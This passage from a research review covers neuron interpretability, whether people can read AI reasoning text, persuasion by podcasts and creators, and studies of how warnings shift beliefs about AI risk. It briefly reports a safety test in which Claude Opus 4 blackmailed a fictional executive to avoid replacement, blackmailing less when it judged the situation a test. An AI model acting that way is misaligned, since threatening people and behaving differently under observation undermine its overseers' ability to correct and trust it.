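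Work in autumn 2026 challenged the standard view that most neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated concepts) and therefore hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

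Researchers have also found single-meaning neurons in much simpler networks. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes networks trained on artificial data grouped into separate clusters. A substantial fraction of the neurons each specialised in a single cluster, and many of these were active mainly for inputs from that cluster. Each cluster lay along its own axis, and human language has no such arrangement, so this result supports the general idea more than the figure of nine in ten.

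Whether a neuron has "one job" depends partly on how people divide the world into categories. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species. The problem appears even in tiny networks whose workings are completely known. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes two such networks, built by hand to sort points on a square into four classes, and calls one monosemantic and the other polysemantic. The labels would have switched if the paper had described the square with its axes turned by 45 degrees.

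The share of neurons that are readable depends on the concepts researchers bring to them. For example, a neuron that responds to every place in the east of a map has one meaning to someone who thinks in terms of north, south, east and west, but to someone who divides the map into north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, the same neuron responds to two things. The labels are still useful, since "east" is a good description of what the neuron responds to.

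Even with a complete set of labels, a researcher might know that one neuron responds to deadlines and another to threats without knowing how the model will combine them in its next reply. The labels may also be incomplete. If nine in ten neurons were readable in a model with a million, 100,000 would still have no clear label. Researchers can detect some of the concepts a model is using, but they can't yet say that they would notice every dangerous plan, which they would need to do for viewers to feel safe.

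A good demonstration can hide this difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or whether people find it coherent, from its faithfulness, or whether it matches what the model did. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence in the model. A video demonstration may be faithful for the neuron on screen and still mislead, because producers naturally pick a neuron that viewers will grasp at once, and viewers may then suppose that the rest of the model is just as clear.

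### Reading what the model writes

Many people would say they have already seen an AI system think, because some chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to show in a video than the activity of a model's neurons. It is in plain English, with words like "Hmm" and "Wait", and reads like someone working through a problem.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning text matter. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple school mathematics problems. They then removed one sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. They turned off random word choice so that chance could not cause the change.

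They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the model's reasoning up to a marked sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the marked one. As a hint, participants saw the start of what the model wrote instead. The best performers earned a bonus.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the apparently empty remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another option restates the problem, including the length of each sprint, and looks like the obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model began to write about what it should find first.

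On average, participants answered 29% of the 50 questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did frequent users of AI or people who took longer over a question. Even when at least half the participants chose the same answer, as they did on 25 questions, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

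Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well above chance, but 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. The below-chance score suggests that people followed a sensible rule that happened to lead them to the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues call the average result a universal failure, but given the large difference between the models, some models' reasoning may be considerably easier to follow than others'.

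The test also uses a narrow meaning of "depends". It measures whether removing a sentence changes the next one, which may or may not change the answer. In the sprint problem, the 60 metres appear in the original question as well as in the tempting option, so the model can still find the number without that sentence. A participant who chose that option may have been right that the model uses the information and wrong only about whether it needs that copy. In another question, most participants correctly saw that "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on a sentence about calculating 25% of 16. When the researchers removed that sentence, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same result.

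Even so, the result is a problem for videos that present this text as the AI's thinking. Suppose a model in a safety test writes that an executive plans to replace it, that it has little time left, and that it will send him a threat. Viewers will conclude that the model made the threat because it was about to be replaced. They may be right, but they can't tell from the text. To find out, researchers would have to remove the sentence about the replacement and run the test many times. If the model threatened the executive just as often, that sentence was not needed to produce the threat.

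Comparing many runs, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates, is better than reading one. But something else in those runs could have led the model both to classify the situation as real and to use blackmail, so the comparison does not show that one caused the other.

Models give more accurate answers when they write out their reasoning, so the text affects what they do, and dismissing it as irrelevant would be the opposite mistake. Some researchers have proposed monitoring it for signs of trouble. If a monitor finds an explicit plan to deceive someone, that is worth investigating, whichever sentence led to it. Harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because a reader may not recognise the sentence that mattered. A presenter could show viewers what can be learned from the text by filming the experiment, deleting a sentence on screen and letting the model continue without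 it.

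## Trusted hosts, stories and clips as means of persuasion

Besides its arguments, a three-hour podcast about AI offers a host whom listeners may feel they know, and often a story. A video version also shows the speakers' faces, and many people see only a one-minute clip of it. Researchers have measured how much these features change people's minds, but they used messages about politics, health and climate change, so the effects could be larger or smaller for AI.

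### Hosts whom listeners feel they know

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided sense of knowing a host or performer personally. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, after noticing that radio and television presenters spoke to their audiences as if to friends, and that audiences felt close to presenters who didn't know they existed. Someone who listens to a podcaster for three hours a week may hear more from him than from most of her friends, including details about his family and health. Creators on social media also answer comments and broadcast live, which makes the relationship feel mutual.

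A listener who would check a stranger's claim may accept the same claim from a host she likes. This is partly reasonable, because a host who has corrected his own mistakes for years has earned more trust than a stranger. But his record on comedy or fitness is a poor guide to whether he can tell a good argument about AI from a bad one.

Who is speaking can matter more than the wording, even when viewers have no long relationship with the speaker. *More than scientists*, a study of climate videos, found that the speaker's characteristics explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act, while a set of message features that included length explained 3%. Whatever their politics, viewers found older, attractive men filmed in natural settings the most motivating.

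### Paying people to follow new creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested what happens when people start following someone new. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five unfamiliar creators from August to December 2024. They decided by lot which kind of creator each person got:

- political creators, who covered the news from a progressive and often partisan viewpoint;
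- lifestyle creators, who posted mainly about subjects such as food, fashion or entertainment but occasionally made a video with a progressive message on policy;
- non-political creators, who almost never mentioned politics.

Some of the remaining participants received fortnightly texts and emails summarising the policy messages that the lifestyle creators drew on, and others received nothing.

A recommendation alone had little effect on what people watched, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics. These participants reported watching about 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, and the main results are for this group.

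Just before the election, people following political or lifestyle creators held more liberal policy views than people following non-political ones, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, or one to four points on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the issue. Most of the gap arose because the people following non-political creators had moved to the right, perhaps from spending more time on social media during a campaign in which conservative content was doing well. The differences between the two progressive groups and people who had received nothing were not statistically significant.

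The evidence from donations is stronger. In January, the researchers asked participants to divide $100 among charities and paid out 50 randomly chosen allocations. In the group that had received nothing, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among people following lifestyle creators and 8 points higher among those following political ones. The effect on donations held up after the researchers corrected for their 94 comparisons, but they estimated a chance of up to 30% that some of the attitude results were false positives.

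Followers of the creators also learned about current politics. Before the election, the group that had received nothing answered 43% of questions on the subject correctly. Followers of political creators scored 19 points higher and followers of lifestyle creators 10 points higher, although the lifestyle group hardly felt that they were following politics more closely.

### Does the creator add anything to the message?

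The texts and emails offer a rough test of this. People who received only those messages were about 5 points more likely to give to a liberal cause than people who received nothing. The lifestyle creators' effect was 7 or 8 points larger. But watching dozens of videos takes far more time than reading five bullet points a fortnight, so the difference may come from attention as much as from trust. The researchers found no clear difference between the creators' and the messages' effects on policy views.

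The lifestyle creators in Chmel and colleagues' study affected policy views about as much as the political creators did, with roughly a quarter of the political content. Participants also rated the lifestyle creators as more trustworthy, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Chmel and colleagues think the similar effect from less political content shows that trust mattered. However, a person's fortieth political video probably changes her views less than her first, and that alone could make each of the lifestyle creators' few political videos look more persuasive.

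Participants who felt more connected to their creators and trusted them more also changed their views more. They rated their connection and trust after months of watching, so some may have trusted a creator because they had come to agree with the creator's views. The researchers checked this by predicting each participant's trust from what they knew about that person before the viewing began, and found a similar but less certain pattern.

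If the result applied to AI, an episode about AI on a general channel such as SciShow might persuade more people per view than another episode on a channel devoted to AI risk. The experiment is a weaker guide to podcasts, because the creators' videos typically lasted 50 to 90 seconds. The researchers also suggested some makers of longer shows, without payment, but participants barely watched them. Some of the researchers also help run the programme that paid the lifestyle creators for their policy videos, though those researchers had no access to the data.

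Other experiments with creators have had mixed results. Chmel and colleagues report that a month-long experiment with college students found no change in attitudes. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave have since published that experiment as *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (2026). *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (Merz and von Sikorski, 2025) found, in studies with 2,960 participants, that influencers' messages made people more confident that their group could respond to a crisis such as climate change, and more willing to take political action. But intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and in the 2024 experiment, following creators had no detectable effect on whether people voted or protested.

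### Joe Rogan and the votes of young men

*The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) uses Rogan's work as a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts league, to study his podcast, whose episodes last for hours. When the UFC holds an event in a city, young men there watch and listen to more Rogan. The researchers compared how these men voted in party primaries before and after an event with how local women and older men voted, and with voting in places that had no event.

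Rogan spoke favourably of Bernie Sanders before the 2016 and 2020 elections and of Donald Trump before the 2024 one. When Sanders was running, the gap between young men and young women in Republican primary voting narrowed by about 1.5 percentage points after UFC events, relative to the gap among older voters. In the 2024 Trump primaries, it widened by about 2.5 points. Trump often appears at UFC events, which might explain the widening but not the earlier narrowing. The reversal suggests that what Rogan said made a difference, although only 8.5% of the podcast's transcript segments had a political slant, compared with between a third and two-thirds of segments on cable news programmes.

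The effect looks large for the amount of extra listening. An event raised young men's chance of watching or listening to Rogan on a given day by about half a percentage point more than other people's, mainly during the following 150 days. That amounts to less than one extra day of Rogan per young man (0.0048 × 150 = 0.72). A few men may have become regular listeners, or the tracking data may have omitted a lot of listening, but some other effect of the events could also have contributed. The voting figures include only people who took part in a primary, so Rogan may have changed which young men turned out without changing anyone's mind.

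Even if podcasts affect their listeners, they might explain little of a national trend. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026) combines two surveys with an analysis of 36,659 podcast episodes. It concludes that podcasts seem to account for only a small part of the widening gap between young men's and young women's votes.

### Getting lost in a story

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied transportation, their term for being so absorbed in a story that attention, feelings and mental images all centre on it. In their experiments, readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied and noticed fewer passages that seemed false. This fits the idea that absorption leaves people with less attention for counter-arguments. The result could also arise because people may become absorbed more easily in stories they already agree with.

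A story also gives its audience less to argue with. When an expert claims that companies will hand important decisions to AI, listeners can ask why they would. But a film can show a tired executive approving an AI's recommendation at midnight because a rival is about to launch, and viewers may never ask how likely that is.

The video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* tells a forecast of AI's next few years as a story, and its ending depends on a long chain of events. Suppose such a story has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A viewer who finds every scene believable may think the ending is likely. A sceptic could make the opposite mistake and treat 17% as the total chance of catastrophe, when other chains of events might also lead there.

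The best-known measurements of film's influence on audiences concern climate change. In 2004, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans about *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age. People who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't. Some of them were probably more worried before they saw it, so the film probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

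Experiments avoid that problem, and their results on stories are mixed. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review, describes an experiment in which videos that told a story changed people's sense of the threat from flu more than informational videos did. The stories were no better at changing whether people felt able to protect themselves, their intentions or their behavior. A documentary about AI might similarly raise viewers' estimates of the danger without making them any more likely to act.

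### Video compared with a transcript

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested what moving pictures and sound add when the words stay the same. Its two experiments, with 7,609 Americans, used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or see nothing.

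The researchers asked separately whether people believed the event had happened and whether they agreed with the message. For example, after showing a clip of Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they asked whether he had really said it and whether public college should be free.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
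| Agreement with the message: video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share: video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, video would raise belief that the event happened by about half a point and agreement by about a fifth of a point. Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage in agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. Video also didn't make people any keener to learn more about the subject than the transcript did.

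Even video's small advantage in agreement may be an overestimate, because it was compared with a transcript with notes about the pictures, which is duller than a good article. But the experiments used short clips and didn't test whether watching a familiar host for hours would have a larger effect. They also didn't test audio alone, which is how many people follow podcasts.

A video of a well-known researcher predicting that AI will cause human extinction is good evidence that the researcher made the prediction. A viewer who had assumed that no serious scientist thought so would be right to reconsider. But the recording provides almost no evidence that the prediction is correct.

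### What a clip leaves out

An authentic clip can still mislead, because the person who cuts it decides which qualifications to keep. For example, a clip of the first 30 seconds of Drew Spartz's video about the Anthropic experiment would include the murder claim but end nine seconds before the narrator says the episode was an experiment. It would also leave out his much later point that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it classified the situation as a test.

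Interviews carry a similar risk, because guests often put a condition and its conclusion in separate sentences. For example, a researcher might say, "Suppose we build these systems before we can control them. Then I think we lose. But I expect we'll slow down first." A clip of only the middle sentence would quote her accurately but mislead viewers about what she expects, because it would present a conditional warning as a prediction.

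None of the studies of creators, Rogan or video compared a clip with the programme it came from. An experiment that did so for AI could assign people at random to one of four groups:

1. The first group would watch a whole interview.
2. The second would watch a one-minute clip of its most striking claim.
3. The third would watch the same clip with the guest's conditions left in, perhaps 15 seconds longer.
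4. The fourth would watch an interview about something else.

Before and afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone to estimate the risk and say how confident they were, and give them a short quiz about AI. They would also ask the first three groups what the guest had claimed and under what conditions. A difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of cutting the conditions. A difference between the first and third would show what the rest of the interview added, including time spent with the host. Many people would abandon the full interview, so the researchers would need to keep them in their original group and record how long they watched. Otherwise they would compare everyone who saw the clip with only the most patient of those who started the interview.

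A format's effect on public opinion depends on both its average effect on each viewer and the number of people it reaches. If a clip changed people's estimates by a tenth as much as the full interview but reached a hundred times as many people, its total effect would be ten times as large.

### How long the effects last

Wittenberg and colleagues questioned people straight after each message, so their results show only the immediate effect. In the creator experiment, the difference in policy views between the groups had disappeared by January, but the difference in donations remained. This is a limited test of whether persuasion lasts, because the January survey began within weeks of the programme's end and participants were still watching several of their assigned creators' videos a week after the payments stopped.

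That continued viewing may be the more important result. Chmel and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study in which researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, and most soon went back to their old habits. People who come to like a creator may keep hearing the same views for years without being paid to, which could reinforce the effect in a way that watching a documentary once does not.

The experiment with the longest follow-up reduced people's exposure to influencers rather than increasing it. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that paying Twitter/X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers improved their feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and that the improvement lasted at least six months. The effect may have lasted because unfollowing an influencer changes what a person sees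 every day until they follow that influencer again.

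## Experiments on whether exposure changes beliefs about AI risk

People who read or hear a warning about AI usually report slightly more worry straight afterwards. Since December 2022, researchers have tested this in six main studies, using news items, short arguments, headlines, longer readings and a live talk. In three of the studies, participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe, and in the main results the average estimate rose by 1 to 7 percentage points. In one small test, people who also saw counterarguments mostly lowered their estimates. Experts hardly changed their views in either of the studies that included them. None of the six studies used a podcast or a documentary.

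### Rises, falls and answers that wobble

The earliest study is now mainly of historical interest, but its way of counting still matters. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory questioned 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50 (*Paper summary*, 2023). Participants listed, in order of likelihood, three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in that time. Each group then read one article or watched one video about the danger from AI and answered again.

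Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. These are gross figures, so they don't subtract the share of people who went down or show the average change across everyone. When classifying changes in the percentage estimates, Georgiadis put people whose estimate fell in the same "no effect" category as people whose estimate stayed the same.

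Gross movement can suggest an effect where there is none, because people rarely give the same answer twice. Suppose 100 people estimate a risk, drink a cup of tea and estimate it again. Twenty give a higher estimate and 20 give a lower one, because they can't remember their first number. The net movement is zero, but a researcher who counted only the rises would report that tea had raised awareness of the risk in 20% of them.

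People's estimates of AI risk can move in either direction after they read an argument. AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers about the future, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds and published the results in 2024. In the main round, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 500 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument and estimated it again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The share who raised it exceeded the share who lowered it by only 5 percentage points, and the mean shift was about 1.3 points. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a gap at least that wide would still have appeared about 6% or 7% of the time.

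One of the eleven arguments in that poll was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, about a threat to humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and only two seemed more compelling to readers than the decoy did. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is unreliable, but some of the change in estimates clearly had nothing to do with the case for AI risk.

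The missing data on falls make little difference for Georgiadis's ranking question. Only the roughly 7% of participants in that round who had named AI beforehand could move down, so net movement must have been close to the gross figure. The bigger problem is that the question may not have measured how likely participants thought extinction was. Someone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity, and must then list three things that could, may write "AI" because it is fresh in her mind, even if she thinks extinction extremely unlikely.

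The percentage estimates are better evidence, because an average includes the people whose estimates fell. The mean rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. But the surveys had no comparison group, and participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. One reader of *Paper summary* warned that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated. Georgiadis found larger effects among people with a bachelor's degree, so a highly educated sample could overstate the effect on the general public.

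### What counterarguments do

In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose changes it reports, 21 lowered their estimates, seven (18%) raised them and 12 kept them the same, a net movement of minus 35%. Some people lowered their estimates even though they rated the argument as fairly compelling. This puzzled the researchers until they suspected that the counterarguments were responsible. They removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall.

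Chance alone is unlikely to produce a split of 21 to 7. But the researchers compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments or not. Forty people is also a very small sample, and AI Impacts calls the project a "small and scrappy poll".

A reader of the post found it embarrassing for humans that counterarguments could reverse the result so easily. The reader suspected that people were reacting merely to the existence of an objection, and suggested following each objection with a reply. But people may have been more sensible than this implies. Estimates in the survey averaged 24%, well above the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023. Someone who got such a figure from films and headlines may never have heard the case against it, and hearing that case is a good reason to lower the estimate.

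The same reasoning could explain why the argument from expert opinion did worst. The argument was that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. Another reader noticed that someone who had just answered 24% would learn that experts were less worried than she was. Campaigners often cite worried experts, but quoting the experts' figure can reassure people who had guessed higher.

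Estimates can also rise when a speaker faces objections. For the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026, Kestin collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, and put them to Soares. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares could answer each objection, as the reader of the AI Impacts post had recommended, and the audience's average estimate went up.

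The two audiences were too different for this comparison to prove that replies cancel out counterarguments, but it suggests that the number of objections in a podcast is a poor measure of its balance. A host who raises ten objections and lets the guest rebut each one may leave listeners more convinced than if he had raised none. A sceptical second guest with equal time might leave them less convinced. Nobody has compared how these formats affect beliefs about AI.

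### Newcomers moved and experts didn't

Of the 89 people who answered both Harvard surveys, 29 (33%) raised their estimate of existential risk, six (7%) lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean estimate rose 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Kestin and Soares report that their data fit an upward tendency 3,734 times better than no tendency. The calculation uses only the 35 people whose answers changed, of whom 29 went up and 6 went down. If each was equally likely to go up or down, the probability of their particular sequence of rises and falls is 0.5³⁵. If the chance of going up was 29/35, the probability is (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, which is 3,734 times larger. This makes random variation a very poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out social pressure, which would also push answers upwards.

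The size of the mean shift depends partly on the answer bands. Kestin and Soares counted every answer in the 40–60% band as 50% and every answer in the 60–80% band as 70%. A rise in someone's real estimate from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, while a rise from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Rose | Fell | Mean shift |
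|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. Most likely, the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account.

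The expert result is weak evidence on its own. Only two of the ten experts moved, both downward, which would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to move up or down. Respondents also called themselves experts based on how much they had heard or read, so the label does not mean that they worked on AI.

The table is also hard to interpret because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views had just changed might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, and people who were unmoved might have overestimated it. That would create some of the pattern even if familiarity made no difference. Asking before the event would have avoided this problem.

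For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those invited. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again.

Three of the passages were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, one from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers liked Russell's passage best. One reader complained of "the usual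 dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, while the Harvard audience listened for about an hour. Before reading, 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so agreement with that statement had limited room to rise.

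Many of Field's experts were new to the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. These experts did not change their minds as the Harvard newcomers did, which suggests that unfamiliar arguments alone are not enough to change beliefs. They may have judged the arguments against what they already knew about machine learning, or the passages may have been too short to explain much.

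Field found that experts who knew the terms from AI safety research were more worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing that research. Worry could just as plausibly lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's experiment gives little support to Field's explanation, since experts who read a warning barely changed their answers.

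### Surer, but better informed?

The Harvard audience's mean confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm and unchangeable view). Thirty-one people became more confident, seven became less confident and 51 did not change. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.80 points.

Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of belief updating, meaning that people revised their views in response to new evidence. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, with a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Kestin and Soares take this to mean that people came away with greater clarity.

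That reading is reasonable, since a newcomer who had been guessing could justifiably move from 1 to 2 on the confidence scale after hearing an hour of argument. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same correlation by raising both the estimate and the confidence of a listener who had learned very little. Easy explanations also tend to make people surer of their judgement. If the talk had helped everyone think more clearly, the people who lowered their estimates should have become surer too, but only six people lowered theirs, which is too few to tell.

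Learning more about a question can also give people reason to doubt their answers. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. A newcomer who learns that specialists disagree this much might sensibly become less sure of her own estimate. Confidence also rose among people whose estimates had not changed. Some may have found good answers to their doubts, but others may have just enjoyed hearing a published author agree with them.

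A knowledge test would have helped to separate these possibilities. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares could have asked people how developers train a language model, why training might produce a goal nobody intended, and why learning from human writing might make a model safer, along with how sure they were of each answer. If the newcomers' scores had risen from 40% to 65% and their confidence from 45% to 65%, that would support the belief-updating account. If their scores had stayed at 40% while their confidence rose to 65%, overconfidence would be the better description. If they could repeat Soares's arguments but not Kestin's objections, they would have learned only one side of the dispute.

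The event's effect is also hard to generalise. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, so he had an interest in the result. The respondents had all chosen to come, and 93% of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares say they don't know whether the result would hold for other speakers, audiences or formats.

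### Human-like wording and alarming content

Critics of AI coverage often object to sentences in which a model "thinks" or "decides", like those in the Spanish-language videos that Padilla analysed. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes beliefs among 815 Americans with no background in computer science.

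Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles, and answered more questions. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations, two about language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. For each technology, the researchers edited the same material into one version that described the technology in human terms and one that didn't. For example, one packet included the phrase "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", where the version without human terms had "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

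The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. When they combined the data for both technologies, "no effect" fit at least three times better than "some effect" for 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

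The fifth packet contained warnings of catastrophe: a report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. Among the 97 people who read it, average ratings fell on two five-point scales. Their rating of AI's effect on society became less positive, falling from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the scale's range. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85.

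Hou and colleagues tested these changes only by comparing the same people before and after reading. Using the neutral packets as a comparison group makes the effect look larger. Averaged over the four neutral groups, the rating of AI's effect on society rose by about 0.10 and confidence in testing rose by about 0.18. Compared with a neutral reading, the catastrophe packet lowered both by about half a point. One reason for caution is that the researchers dropped people who failed a reading test. This removed three of the 100 people who had the catastrophe packet but 38 of the 200 in one neutral group, so the remaining groups may have been less alike than the original ones.

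The result on loss of control is harder to interpret. Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell slightly after the catastrophe packet, from 3.21 to 3.07, and Hou and colleagues call this inconclusive. They asked different questions before and after the packet. The earlier questions included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the stronger claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. People would agree less with the stronger claim regardless of what they read in between.

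Comparison with the neutral groups again avoids this problem, because they answered the same two sets of questions. All five groups averaged between 3.17 and 3.23 before reading. Afterwards, the catastrophe group averaged 3.07, the two language-model groups 2.88 and 2.81, and the two recommendation-system groups 2.44 and 2.49. People who had read about catastrophe were therefore more worried about losing control than the other readers.

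The gap between the two neutral subjects is also relevant to programmes about interpretability. Both language-model packets included the claim that nobody fully understands these systems, and a later question was whether AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. Readers may have been agreeing with something they had just been told, or the claim may have made them more worried about control in general. Hou and colleagues did not compare these groups on this outcome, and the two subjects differ in many other ways, so an experiment that added or removed only that claim would be more informative.

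Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. They add that human-like language could still have an effect over months of exposure, which a single reading can't test. No participant gave a probability of extinction or rated their confidence in their views. The reading test did measure some knowledge, but the researchers used it to remove inattentive readers, not to find out what people had learned.

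Other ways of presenting a warning do seem to make a difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as biased facial recognition or deepfakes. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This fits the earlier research on narrative transportation better than the research on wording, since changing "processes" to "thinks" does not give readers a person to care about.

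An Oxford master's student tested emotional appeals about existential risk from AI on 1,200 Americans. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports that fear and a credible message were the main factors that raised people's sense of risk. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people thought it would work. A film that only frightens viewers might therefore change their estimate of the danger more than their views on policy.

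### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think the warnings persuade people. Emily Bender and others have argued that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, a documentary about extinction could leave viewers less concerned about problems they might encounter this year.

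In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether exposure changes beliefs about AI risk. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the style the same across groups.

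Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence on a ten-point scale was weaker. Even after reading about extinction, people still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

For concern about present harms, the results varied:

- In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised people's view of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.12 and could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.
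- In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered people's view of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.
- In the third and largest experiment, that measure rose by 0.11, which was not significant.

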